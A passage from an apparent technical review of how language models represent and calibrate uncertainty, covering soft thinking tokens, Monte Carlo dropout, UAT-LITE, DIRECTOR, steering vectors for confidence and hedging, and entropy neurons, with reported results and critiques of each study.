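| QwQ-32B | 82.4 | 82.6 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0 | 76.9 | 79.2 | 83.4 |

The last column shows the effect of adding randomness to the weights. The software adds a random number $g_k$, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to each candidate's log probability and applies a softmax with a temperature of 0.5:

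$$w_k = \frac{\exp\bigl((\log p_k + g_k)/0.5\bigr)}{\sum_j \exp\bigl((\log p_j + g_j)/0.5\bigr)}$$

With Gumbel noise, a candidate's chance of getting the largest weight in the blend equals its original probability. A network that follows the candidate with the largest weight therefore takes different paths, much as it does under ordinary sampling, and this explains most of the recovery. Scores with Gumbel noise were only 0.4 to 1.1 points above those with ordinary sampling, and Dirichlet noise beat ordinary sampling for only one of the three models.

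The repair makes Soft Thinking more accurate without making the network average its candidates. It also makes the soft token a weaker signal of uncertainty, because the weights in any one blend no longer match the model's probabilities. *CoTS* (2026) similarly mixes the embedding of a sampled token with the soft blend to keep the input closer to ordinary text.

These results conflict with the gains Zhang and colleagues reported. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME 2024, both teams report 72.1% for ordinary sampling, but Soft Thinking scored 76.7% in the original tests and 62.0% in Wu and colleagues' tests. The early-stopping rule may explain part of the gap, since Wu and colleagues describe a procedure that ends only when the end marker ranks first.

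Early stopping does not seem to fully explain the conflicting results for Soft Thinking. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, reran the method on QwQ-32B with early stopping and still found no gain over ordinary tokens. Soft Thinking scored about 76% on AIME 2024, against 77.3% for ordinary tokens, and 96.8% on the easier MATH500, against 97.1%.

### Blends with equal weights

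At every fiftieth reasoning step, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues replaced the current soft token with its most probable candidate, left all earlier soft tokens in place and compared the hidden states with and without the replacement. For QwQ-32B, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, averaged 0.996. The tokens favoured in the middle layers were also almost the same.

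The paper also reports that the soft tokens' weights had an average entropy of only 0.18 nats, about the same as a 96% to 4% split between two tokens. The input therefore contained little uncertainty for the network to lose.

The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with equal weights on the top 3, 10 or 15 candidates. The middle layers still came close to the state produced by the most probable candidate alone. This result is more telling because equal weights don't show which candidate was the most probable, so the network must have favoured it for another reason, presumably that it fitted the preceding text best. If equal and very unequal weights lead to nearly the same hidden state, the weights have little influence on what follows, which is a reading failure.

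Blending the embeddings of three candidate tokens with equal weights, however, lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy on MATH500 to 94.0% and made its reasoning about a quarter longer than with ordinary tokens. Small disturbances can add up over thousands of steps, which may also be why the plain average of five embeddings did so badly in the original study.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute the loss of the other candidates to training on next-token prediction. They gave Pythia-1B, a small open model, equal blends of randomly chosen tokens and measured the entropy of its output. The entropy was close to the maximum in a copy with random weights, fell gradually during training, and was low in the trained model. The comparison with random weights is weaker evidence than it seems, because such a network gives nearly uniform predictions for almost any input. A better baseline would be the average of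 the trained model's predictions for the separate tokens. If the output for the blend had much lower entropy than that average, the model would have discarded some of the candidates.

### Blends in diffusion language models

The experiments so far used autoregressive models, which write one token after another. A diffusion language model starts with placeholder tokens and fills in several at each step, which can produce combinations that make no sense. For example, a model asked to name either New York or San Diego may choose "New" for the first position and "Diego" for the second.

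Soft tokens can pass information between positions before the model commits to an answer. The usual method keeps part of the placeholder embedding and adds a blend of the top candidates:

$$e_{\text{soft}} = (1-\lambda)\,e_{\text{mask}} + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i E_i$$

Here $e_{\text{mask}}$ is the placeholder's embedding and $\lambda$ sets how far the input moves towards the candidates. Earlier methods trained the model to handle these inputs, but *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that simply adding soft tokens to the inputs disrupts the model's use of placeholders and makes training unstable.

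Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, found a version that works without training. They observed that the placeholder's embedding is almost perpendicular to the blend of candidates, with an average angle of 89.4 degrees in the model LLaDA. A linear mix of two such vectors is shorter than either one, and its direction depends on their lengths. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mix averaged only 86% of the placeholder's length and covered 60% of the angle from the placeholder to the blend, instead of half.

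Their correction moves along an arc. If $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors, and $\hat{e}_{\text{mask}}$ and $\hat{m}$ are the placeholder's embedding and the blend of candidates, each scaled to length 1, then

$$e_{\text{soft}} = \|e_{\text{mask}}\| \left[\frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\hat{e}_{\text{mask}} + \frac{\sin(\lambda\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\hat{m}\right]$$

At 90 degrees and $\lambda = 0.3$, the bracket is 0.89 times the placeholder's direction plus 0.45 times the candidates' direction. The result has the same length as the placeholder and has turned exactly 30% of the way towards the candidates' direction.

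The researchers then tested whether the model's predictions match the average. They wrote 70 prompts with two to four open positions and two permitted answers each. For every prompt, they ran the frozen model on all combinations of ordinary inputs that the soft tokens could stand for, including the placeholder, and computed both the averaged and the multiplied prediction. The Jensen–Shannon divergences between these and the prediction from the soft tokens were:

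| Model | From the averaged prediction | From the multiplied prediction |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 0.210 | 0.041 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 0.050 | 0.002 |
| LLaDA-2.0 mini | 0.220 | 0.084 |
| Dream | 0.057 | 0.012 |

All four models came closer to multiplying. Kawamura and colleagues conclude that preserving uncertainty does not fully explain why soft tokens help. They suggest that soft tokens help by favouring candidates that agree with each other.

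A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that, ignoring the placeholder, the first position is 60% "New" and 40% "San". After "New", the model gives "York" 99% and "Diego" 1%, and after "San" the reverse. Averaging gives "York" 60%. Multiplying gives it 71%, because it amplifies a small lead in the first position when each candidate makes the other's continuation very unlikely. If the second position likewise raises the weight of "New", the model becomes less likely to write "New Diego".

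The mechanism improves accuracy. When Dream filled in four tokens per step on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it solved 17.7% with plain placeholders, 23.8% with straight-line blends and 32.3% with corrected blends. But the mechanism should also harm calibration, because if the original 60% was calibrated, 71% is 11 percentage points too high.

The evidence for multiplying comes from short artificial prompts, because the number of combinations grows too quickly for longer ones. It also comes from one value of $\lambda$, 0.3, which leaves most of the weight on the placeholder.

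### Blended tokens as messages between agents

*Stream of Belief* (Yao, Dong and Du, 2026) provides possible evidence that frozen autoregressive models can get useful information from blended inputs. Four copies of a model work on the same question, and each writes a block of 384 soft tokens instead of a text draft. In every cycle, each copy receives the other three blocks, writes a new block, and then revises it once more on its own. The cycles stop when the majority answer stays the same. Each copy then writes a short solution from its own block, and a majority vote decides the final answer.

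With Qwen3-8B, this method scored 76.3% on MedQA's medical exam questions, against 73.7% for an ordinary text debate and 64.0% for the best of the other methods that exchange or reason with vectors. On MATH-500 it scored 77.2%, below the text debate's 86.4% but well above the 65.6% of the best other vector method. Longer blocks improved accuracy more consistently than additional copies or cycles did, so the blocks seem to contain useful content.

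The comparison with Soft Thinking is not very informative because both methods were limited to the same number of sequential steps, which was probably too few for Soft Thinking. It scored only 5.5% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Its score for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 also differs between two tables in the paper, at 23.2% and 57.2%.

It is less clear that the blending itself helped. The cosine distance between a soft token and the nearest ordinary embedding averaged 0.020 at the start, whereas an equal blend of two perpendicular embeddings of the same length would be 0.29 from either one. By the sixteenth cycle, the average had fallen to about 0.0003, so the blocks were almost indistinguishable from ordinary text. Yao and colleagues interpret this as the agents' beliefs settling on particular tokens. It could also mean that the messages worked because each vector was close to a single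 readable token. Replacing every soft token with its most probable candidate would separate these explanations, but the paper's ablations instead vary the length of the blocks and the numbers of agents, cycles and revisions.

### Whether training changes the result

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also studied Coconut, a method that trains a model to reason with vectors. Each step feeds the model's last hidden state directly back in as input, instead of a blend of token embeddings. The task was to follow links between made-up categories, for example to decide whether Rex is a "blicket" or a "gorple".

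Removing the vectors from four pretrained models that had been fine-tuned in this way lowered accuracy by at most one point, because the models had learned to find the answer directly from the question. Small models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the task did depend on the vectors. Without them, a two-layer model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. The two-layer model's hidden states also gave substantial probability to several possible next categories, so a transformer can learn to carry more than one candidate at a time.

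Width mattered more than depth. A two-layer model with vectors of 768 numbers scored 96.0% on average, while a 12-layer model with vectors of 320 numbers scored 72.4% and hardly used its reasoning vectors. Both models had about 15 million parameters.

For larger pretrained models, training on soft tokens removes the disadvantage but adds little to the accuracy of a single answer. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (Koriagin, Aksenov et al., 2026) compares several versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on five mathematics benchmarks. Before further training, the model averaged 58.1% with ordinary tokens and 56.3% with soft ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, raised the ordinary-token average to 61.3%. SofT-GRPO, a version of the same training that adds Gumbel noise to the soft tokens, reached 61.4%. Soft tokens had a clearer advantage when only one of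 32 attempts had to be right, scoring 85.2% against 82.4%. This suggests that they produce more varied reasoning, which helps the model find a correct answer but does not help anyone decide which attempt to trust.

### Accuracy, agreement and calibration

The single-candidate and multiplication results may differ because the inputs differ. In a diffusion model, the placeholder is a familiar input that means "not yet decided", and a soft token with $\lambda = 0.3$ changes it only moderately. A network is closer to linear over a small change, and if it is linear up to the logits, blending candidates multiplies their predictions. An autoregressive model is trained only on decided tokens before the current position, and a soft token replaces one of them entirely. Its early layers may therefore treat the blend as a slightly distorted version of the best-fitting candidate. Wu and colleagues compared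 the soft-token predictions with those of single candidates but did not compute the multiplied prediction, so autoregressive models may also multiply predictions to some extent when the candidates are close.

None of these studies measured calibration. They reported accuracy, the length of the reasoning or the similarity between predictions. Kawamura and colleagues came closest, because the averaged prediction is the calibrated one if the separate predictions are calibrated, but they did not check the probabilities against correct answers.

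For a direct test, researchers could write versions of the office example in which the office is in Paris 50%, 60% or 90% of the time, and feed in soft tokens with matching weights. If the model averages, its probability for "France" should be 36%, 42% and 63%. If it follows only "Paris", the probability will be 70% every time. The same texts could also state the odds in words, to test whether the model uses a probability better when it is written out than when it is encoded only in the proportions of a blended vector.

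## Benchmark tests of randomness inside the network

A soft token carries the uncertainty from a single run of the network. Other methods run the network several times on the same input, randomly changing something inside it each time, and treat disagreement between the runs as a sign of uncertainty.

### Monte Carlo dropout

During training, dropout sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally switch it off after training. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference, which considers many possible settings of the weights instead of one. Monte Carlo dropout therefore leaves dropout on after training, so that each run acts like a different plausible network.

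The final prediction is the average over $M$ runs, $\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p^{(m)}$. A common measure of disagreement is the entropy of this average minus the average entropy of the separate runs:

$$D = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p^{(m)})$$

Suppose a question has two options, and half the runs give the first option a probability of 90% while the other half give it 30%. The average is 60% and $D$ is 0.30 bits. If every run gives 60%, the average is the same but $D$ is zero, because the runs agree even though the prediction is uncertain. Like semantic entropy, $D$ is also zero when every run gives the same high probability to the same wrong answer.

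Averaging across runs can correct an overconfident probability, but software does this after the runs have finished, so no layer of the network receives information about how much they disagreed. Feeding that disagreement into later runs to change their computation could change which evidence the network uses, and therefore its answer.

### How UAT-LITE feeds disagreement into attention

Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, tried this on classifiers from the BERT family, without changing their weights. Their method keeps dropout on and records the embedding $z_j$ of each token $j$ in every run. The token's uncertainty is the standard deviation over runs, averaged over the $d$ coordinates of the embedding:

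$$U_j = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} \text{Std}_m\bigl(z_{j,k}^{(m)}\bigr)$$

Each run uses the estimate of $U$ from the runs before it. One run has no spread, so the method can start to affect attention only in the third run. In every layer, it then multiplies the raw attention score that position $i$ gives to position $j$:

$$\tilde s_{ij} = s_{ij}\,\exp(-\lambda u_{ij})$$

The constant $\lambda$ was 0.5 in the main tests. The final step averages the logits of all runs, which lowers confidence less than averaging their probabilities. For example, runs at 99% and 50% give 91% when their logits are averaged and 74.5% when their probabilities are averaged.

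$U$ probably does not measure the model's uncertainty. Standard dropout at rate $p$ sets a coordinate with value $e$ to zero with probability $p$ and to $e/(1-p)$ otherwise, which gives a standard deviation of $|e|\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. At the embedding dropout rate of 0.1, this is $|e|/3$, so over many runs $U$ approaches a third of the average absolute value of the coordinates. The embedding depends only on the token and its position, so "bank" in fourth position gets the same expected score whether or not the surrounding words make its meaning clear.

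Hossain and colleagues report that $U$ is almost uncorrelated with the length of the embedding, and take this as evidence that $U$ doesn't just measure size. But random noise would give that result too. Doubling all embeddings should not change which tokens vary most, but when they did this, the new ranking of tokens correlated with the old one at only 0.21 on one dataset and 0.10 on another.

How the method uses $U$ in attention is a separate problem. The paper describes the method as reducing attention to unstable tokens, but by default $u_{ij}$ is $U_i$, the uncertainty of the position doing the attending, so the factor is the same for every token that position attends to. A factor of 0.5 therefore flattens the attention weights just as a temperature of 2 flattens token probabilities. The least attended token gains weight even if it is the most unstable.

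A variant sets $u_{ij}$ to $U_j$, so the factor depends on the token that supplies the information. It works as intended only for positive scores. If a stable token has a score of 1 and an unstable one has −2, the unstable token gets 5% of the attention. Multiplying its score by 0.5 changes the score to −1 and raises its share to 12%. Subtracting $\lambda U_j$ from the score instead would always lower the share of a token that is more unstable than the others, as a graded mask does for an unreliable source. In the tests, the $U_j$ variant had the lowest ECE on two of three datasets but sharply reduced accuracy on the third, so Hossain and colleagues made the other version the default.

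### UAT-LITE's calibration results

The main tests used BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters, on three tasks: whether a passage answers a question (SQuAD 2.0), how one sentence relates logically to another (MNLI), and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). The ECEs were:

| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.187 | 0.082 | 0.053 | 0.107 |
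| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 runs | 0.160 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.089 |
| UAT-LITE, 10 runs | 0.165 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.096 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.079 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.037 |
| UAT-LITE with temperature scaling | 0.076 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.038 |

The abstract gives an average relative reduction of about 20%, but the fall from 0.107 to 0.096 is 10%. Only MNLI improved by about 20%. On SST-2, the ECE rose by 14%, and the three relative changes average out to a 6% reduction.

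Temperature scaling did far better at almost no cost. (SNGP, which replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process and needs its own training, averaged 0.010, but Hossain and colleagues warn that its calibration is sensitive to implementation details.)

Plain Monte Carlo dropout also beat UAT-LITE on all three datasets, so the table provides no evidence that feeding the disagreement back helped. UAT-LITE did beat a dropout baseline with the same dropout rates but unchanged attention, which averaged 0.116. Hossain and colleagues conclude from this that randomness alone does not explain the improvement. The case for the attention step therefore depends on the choice of dropout baseline.

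In an ablation on SQuAD 2.0 that switched on one stage at a time, uncertainty in attention improved calibration by 21.1%, while randomness in the embeddings alone made it 3.1% worse. Combining the attention stage with the adjustment to the final decision worked best. This suggests that changing attention matters more than adding noise, but the benefit could come from flattening attention in general. Two other penalty formulas gave similar results, which fits that explanation. Replacing $U$ with the same constant for every token would test it directly. The SQuAD figures also vary a lot within the paper. UAT-LITE with BERT-base has an ECE of 0.165 in the main table and 0.062 in an appendix comparison of different models.

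Adding UAT-LITE to temperature scaling lowered the ECE on only one of four test sets of unfamiliar data, although Hossain and colleagues argue that the two methods are complementary, especially on such data. The exception was HANS, which contains sentence pairs whose shared words suggest a wrong answer. The ECE there fell from 0.228 to 0.191, while accuracy stayed at about 48%. On the other three sets, the ECE rose by 0.002 to 0.006. UAT-LITE also did not make confidence a better guide to which MNLI answers to withhold. The error rate averaged over all levels of coverage was 14.8% with it and 14.5% without.

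Ten runs took 1,427 milliseconds per batch, 22.7 times as long as one ordinary run (63 milliseconds). Model size may also be an obstacle. In a comparison of five BERT models, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell for the four smaller ones but rose from 0.152 to 0.172 for BERT-large, which has 335 million parameters.

### Variational neurons

UAT-LITE adds randomness to a finished model. Ruffenach (2026), in *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling*, instead trained small language models with random units from the start, so that later layers could learn to work with the noise. These units replace the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes every position separately after attention. Each unit computes a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ from its input, draws a random value and converts it into an output:

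$$z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1), \qquad y = g(z)$$

Training minimizes the usual next-token loss plus two other terms. The first is a KL divergence that penalizes the distance between the unit's distribution and the distribution expected from its recent history. The second keeps the unit's activity within a set range, since the random part has little effect if activity is too low and makes the network unstable if activity is too high.

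The models had three layers and were trained on short stories. In the main comparison, which used about 20,000 examples, the random units raised next-token accuracy from 22.6% to 24.0%. They had no consistent effect on calibration. The model with random units had a higher ECE than an ordinary model of the same design in the main comparison (0.051 against 0.035), but a lower ECE with 2,000 examples (0.044 against 0.060).

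The accuracy gain may have little to do with representing uncertainty. In the main comparison, the ordinary model's validation loss began to rise after the third of five passes through the data, while the loss of the model with internal randomness kept falling. Noise during training often reduces this kind of overfitting, which is the usual reason for using dropout.

The trained model also made little use of its random units beyond the first layer. In layers two and three, the KL term was close to zero, so the units' distributions hardly depended on the current input. Disagreement between runs accounted for only 2.8% of the model's total uncertainty about the next token, although the most probable token changed fairly often from run to run.

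### A small random network in place of the layers

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration*, leave the original model frozen and train a small network to imitate its layers. The method, DIRECTOR, treats the hidden states from one layer to the next as steps of a random process, similar to the steps by which a diffusion model turns noise into an image. If $X_t$ is the hidden state with $t$ steps to go, the small network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state, and software samples from them:

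$$X_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(m_\theta(X_t, t),\; \sigma^2_\theta(X_t, t)\bigr)$$

The same small network handles every step, so noise from one step passes through all the later ones. Training matches the network's means and spreads to those of the original layers and also minimizes the log loss on the correct labels. The target spreads come from treating attention as a Gaussian process, a model that gives a range of plausible outputs instead of a single one. After training, the small network replaces the layers it was trained to match.

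For text, the original was a five-layer transformer with 3.38 million parameters, and the small network had 2.59 million. The tasks were to classify film reviews (IMDB) and to judge whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA). Some of the original models already had Gaussian-process attention. The ECEs, averaged over five runs for IMDB and 40 for CoLA, were:

| Original model | IMDB, original | IMDB, DIRECTOR | CoLA, original | CoLA, DIRECTOR |
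|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.264 | 0.233 |
| Gaussian-process attention in the last layer | 0.055 | 0.032 | 0.225 | 0.175 |
| Gaussian-process attention in all layers | 0.078 | 0.023 | 0.199 | 0.157 |

DIRECTOR lowered the ECE in every case. But for the ordinary transformer, temperature scaling did better than DIRECTOR on IMDB, with an ECE of 0.029, and equally well on CoLA, with 0.232. DIRECTOR's best results came from models whose attention already represented uncertainty. The results also varied widely between runs. On CoLA, with Gaussian-process attention in the last layer, an earlier set of five runs showed the ECE falling from 0.250 to 0.138, more than twice the improvement found over 40 runs.

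DIRECTOR trains a new network on the labels, so its improvement may not come from randomness. Dao and colleagues tested this on image classifiers by training the same small network through ordinary imitation of the original network's outputs. It was less accurate and less well calibrated than DIRECTOR, so the random states or the layer-by-layer training seem to have helped. The choice of small network had an even larger effect: replacing the small transformer with a plain feed-forward network lowered the ECE from 0.089 to 0.014, but also lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 81.2%.

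The method uses much less compute than UAT-LITE. On images, training the small network took 1.75 hours, compared with 3.85 hours for the original model. Inference took 27% longer but used less memory.

The largest language model in the tests was Qwen-2.5 with 494 million parameters, which Dao and colleagues had fine-tuned to classify film reviews. They replaced only the last three layers because replacing all would have taken too much computation. The ECE improved slightly, from 0.059 to 0.055.

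### From classifiers to large generative models

A classifier chooses one option from a fixed list, so averaging its outputs across runs gives a probability for each option. A generative model may write a different text in each run, so researchers have to either group the answers by meaning, as for semantic entropy, or hold one text fixed and compare the probabilities that different runs give to its tokens.

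Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* that many popular language models contain no dropout. Gal and Ghahramani's argument applies to networks trained with dropout, so adding it after training only introduces noise whose size someone has to choose.

Liu and colleagues added random numbers to the feed-forward activations in roughly the top third of the layers. They sampled ten answers per question and measured the entropy of the final answers. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, the noise raised the AUROC for detecting wrong answers by 0.02 to 0.07 in six models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. For Llama-2-7B, the AUROC rose from 0.716 to 0.761 without a loss of accuracy. On TriviaQA's short factual questions, the gains were at most 0.02. Noise inside the network can thus improve discrimination in generative models, at least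 on multi-step problems, but it does not necessarily improve calibration.

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, measured calibration in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They generated one solution to each mathematics problem with dropout off, then reran the model on that fixed text several times with dropout on. The method assigned high confidence when the runs gave similar predictions for the tokens of the final answer. On GSMHard, a version of GSM8K with harder numbers, this method had the lowest ECE of six methods for all five models. For Llama-3.1-8B, its ECE was 0.152, compared with 0.622 for the average probability of the answer's tokens. On two easier datasets, the dropout method was best in only one of ten comparisons, and averaging the token probabilities over the whole solution usually did better.

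The dropout rate had to be tuned for each model and dataset. A higher rate tends to produce more disagreement and therefore lower confidence, so tuning it works partly like fitting a temperature. When labelled answers are available, isotonic regression is a simpler correction. It fits a rising curve from confidence to accuracy, and it brought the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B's answer-token probabilities on GSMHard to 0.064. It beat uncorrected dropout for four of the five models on that dataset and needs no extra runs, whereas dropout needed about five.

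In both studies, software compares the runs after they finish, and the model never receives a signal of how much they disagreed. Hossain and colleagues leave applying such a signal to attention in generative models for future work. In a generative model, a change in attention would affect every later token, so an unsuitable rule, such as multiplying negative scores, could do more damage than in a classifier that makes a single choice.

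## Steering experiments on hidden states

Steering adds a vector to a hidden state, but unlike random noise, the vector points in a direction that researchers chose because it separates uncertain cases from certain ones. If the later layers use that direction, adding the vector should change how confidently the model writes.

### Finding and adding a confidence direction

The usual method is the one that Kumaran and colleagues used for Gemma 3 27B, which subtracts one average hidden state from another. With $U$ as a set of uncertain cases, $C$ as a set of certain ones and $h(x)$ as the residual stream at one layer and token position, the vector is

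$$v = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x \in U} h(x) - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} h(x)$$

During generation, researchers scale this vector to length 1, multiply it by a strength $\alpha$ and add it to the residual stream.

If the two averages are (6, 5) and (2, 2), the difference is (4, 3) and the direction is (0.8, 0.6). A strength of 2 moves the hidden state (1, 1) to (2.6, 2.2). A negative strength moves the state towards certainty.

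The two sets should differ in confidence and in little else, because the vector captures every difference between them. Kumaran therefore used only questions the model had answered correctly. He took the 100 with the highest confidence and the 100 with the lowest, balanced them across the four answer positions, and tested the vector on 200 other questions. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* poses each question with 11 prompts that call for different levels of confidence and compares the hidden states within each question. This cancels out the question's difficulty, but the resulting direction may partly reflect instruction-following.

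Researchers mostly choose the layer, position and strength of steering by trial. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, looked for directions that mark ambiguous sentences. They chose the layer where steering changed the model's judgement of ambiguous sentences much more than its judgement of clear ones, usually in the lower middle of the network. The effect of steering also depends on position. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), steering at the first token of the answer had no effect. Strength is hard to compare between models because some have hidden states with much larger norms than others, so Nikas and colleagues give strength as a percentage of the average norm, from 0.1% to 200%.

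The direction that best separates the two sets is not always the best one to add. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B when its instructions conflicted. Adding an average of several probe directions raised the success measure from 0.132 to 0.530. The mean difference separated the cases best, but adding it raised the measure to only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition.

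### Steering how much a model hedges

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for a hidden-state direction that controls hedging, such as "I'm not sure, but". A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated how much doubt each answer expressed. The researchers then averaged the hidden states at the last token of the questions with the most hedged answers, and subtracted the same average for the questions with the least hedged answers.

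Adding the direction at every token position increased hedging, and subtracting it reduced hedging, in three models and on three sets of factual questions. A direction computed from one set also worked on the other two. Ji and colleagues conclude that a single direction governs hedging. The experiment shows that this direction is enough to change hedging, but other directions might change it too.

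Hedging correlated only loosely with semantic entropy, with an average correlation of 0.28 to 0.34 in the three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 0.60 in Llama-3.1-70B. Many wrong answers had high semantic entropy but little hedging, meaning the model gave different answers across samples but stated each as fact. Some of the mismatch is harmless. For example, a model that always replies "I don't know" hedges as much as possible but has zero semantic entropy because all its replies agree.

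The mismatch helps to detect wrong answers. With Llama-3.1-8B on the question set PopQA, adding hedging to semantic entropy raised a classifier's AUROC from 0.712 to 0.757. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, however, the two signals together beat the better single signal by at most 0.045, and once they did slightly worse. Ji and colleagues also counted refusals as not wrong, which makes hedging a better predictor than it would be among actual answers.

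They then steered only the questions that the detector flagged, with a separate strength for each:

$$\alpha(x) = \min\bigl(\max(s(x) - u(x),\, 0),\; \alpha_{\max}\bigr)$$

Here $s(x)$ is the semantic entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $u(x)$ is the amount of hedging. A question with values of 0.8 and 0.1 gets a strength of 0.7 if the maximum allows it. A question with 0.2 and 0.6 gets zero, so the method can add hedging but never remove it. The average results over the three question sets were:

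| Model | Confident wrong answers | All wrong answers | Right answers | Refusals | Correlation of hedging with semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 32.4% → 25.7% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 0.34 → 0.55 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 46.9% → 35.4% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 0.28 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 48.1% → 43.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 0.32 → 0.39 |
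| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 29.7% → 27.0% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 0.60 → 0.76 |

Much of the improvement consists of refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, confident wrong answers fell by 10.1 points. About 6.7 points of these became refusals, and the other 3.4 were still wrong but hedged. The new refusals also replaced 2.1 points of right answers. That is about three wrong answers replaced for every right one, although right answers had originally outnumbered wrong ones by three to two. This good targeting comes from choosing which questions to steer, since the steering direction is the same for all of them.

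A control experiment supports this reading. When Ji and colleagues added random vectors on the flagged questions, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of confident wrong answers on TriviaQA fell from 23.3% to 20.1%, compared with 19.0% for the hedging direction. The difference was much larger on Natural Questions, where the rate fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with random vectors and to 26.2% with the hedging direction.

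Ji and colleagues use "calibration" to mean agreement between hedging and semantic entropy, and they did not measure expected calibration error. The method cannot correct wrong answers that a model repeats every time, because their semantic entropy is low.

### A late correction in the network

Some calibration seems to happen inside the network without any steering. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) applied the final readout to the hidden state after every layer and measured accuracy and ECE on MMLU. In Phi-2, accuracy rose from layer 22 and levelled off by about layer 26. ECE rose until about layer 28, then fell until the last layer, 31, while accuracy hardly changed. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B showed a similar pattern.

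Joshi and colleagues call this a "confidence correction phase". The readout may instead distort the probabilities for the earlier layers, because training fitted it only to the last layer. The model never uses the overconfident probabilities at layer 28.

They then looked for a direction behind the correction. With $A_i$ as the residual stream after layer $i$, they averaged the last three steps, each scaled to length 1:

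$$\hat c = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=29}^{31} \frac{A_i - A_{i-1}}{\|A_i - A_{i-1}\|}$$

Adding a small multiple of $\hat c$ to the residual stream lowered Phi-2's ECE without reducing its accuracy. A direction computed on the humanities questions also worked on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA. However, the method did not carry over to Mistral or LLaMA-2, and Joshi and colleagues say their results only "weakly" suggest a separate calibration subspace. The added vector is also the same for every question. If a model is overconfident on most questions, anything that makes its probabilities less extreme will lower its ECE, as a single temperature does.

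### How entropy neurons change confidence

Stolfo and colleagues use the term "entropy neurons" for last-layer neurons that adjust confidence through the LayerNorm scale. To find the directions in the residual stream that the readout barely uses, they applied singular value decomposition to the readout matrix, which ranks the directions by how strongly they affect its output. In GPT-2 Small, the last dozen or so of the 768 directions have almost no effect.

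Entropy neurons write to those last directions, which makes the hidden state longer. Normalization then shrinks the logits, much as a higher temperature would. These neurons have unusually large weights even though training penalizes large weights, which suggests they are useful.

Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of ordinary text followed by the same 100 tokens. The model becomes very confident in the second half because it can copy from the first. When the researchers kept one entropy neuron's activity from rising above its first-half average during the repetition, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron had therefore been lowering the model's confidence. Disabling three attention heads that detect repetition brought the neuron's activity close to its first-half level, which suggests that the neuron responds to repetition.

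On ordinary text, this neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right and prevented large losses when it was confidently wrong. In one example, the model wrongly predicted that "Mes" would continue as "otherapy", and the neuron's activity limited the loss. Entropy neurons therefore work like a temperature that changes from token to token, which a fixed steering vector cannot do.

Later work supports the mechanism. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* found that disabling three of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium changed the entropy of the predictions much more than the loss. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into simpler features, and studied the features that lie in directions the readout ignores. Disabling some of these changed the entropy far more than disabling random features, and the effect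 shrank when the researchers held the normalization scale constant. Disabling others in the same subspace had almost no effect.

Entropy neurons may not explain why further training makes chat models overconfident. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same neurons, with similar weights, before and after that training. But it compared only the weights, not how active the neurons are, which could also have changed.

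They do not explain Joshi and colleagues' direction either, because it does not lie only in the part of the residual stream that does not affect the readout. When the researchers removed the weakest 5% to 15% of the readout's directions, Phi-2's accuracy stayed about the same and its ECE changed only slightly. Calibration in Phi-2 must therefore depend on other mechanisms as well.

### Changing entropy on instruction

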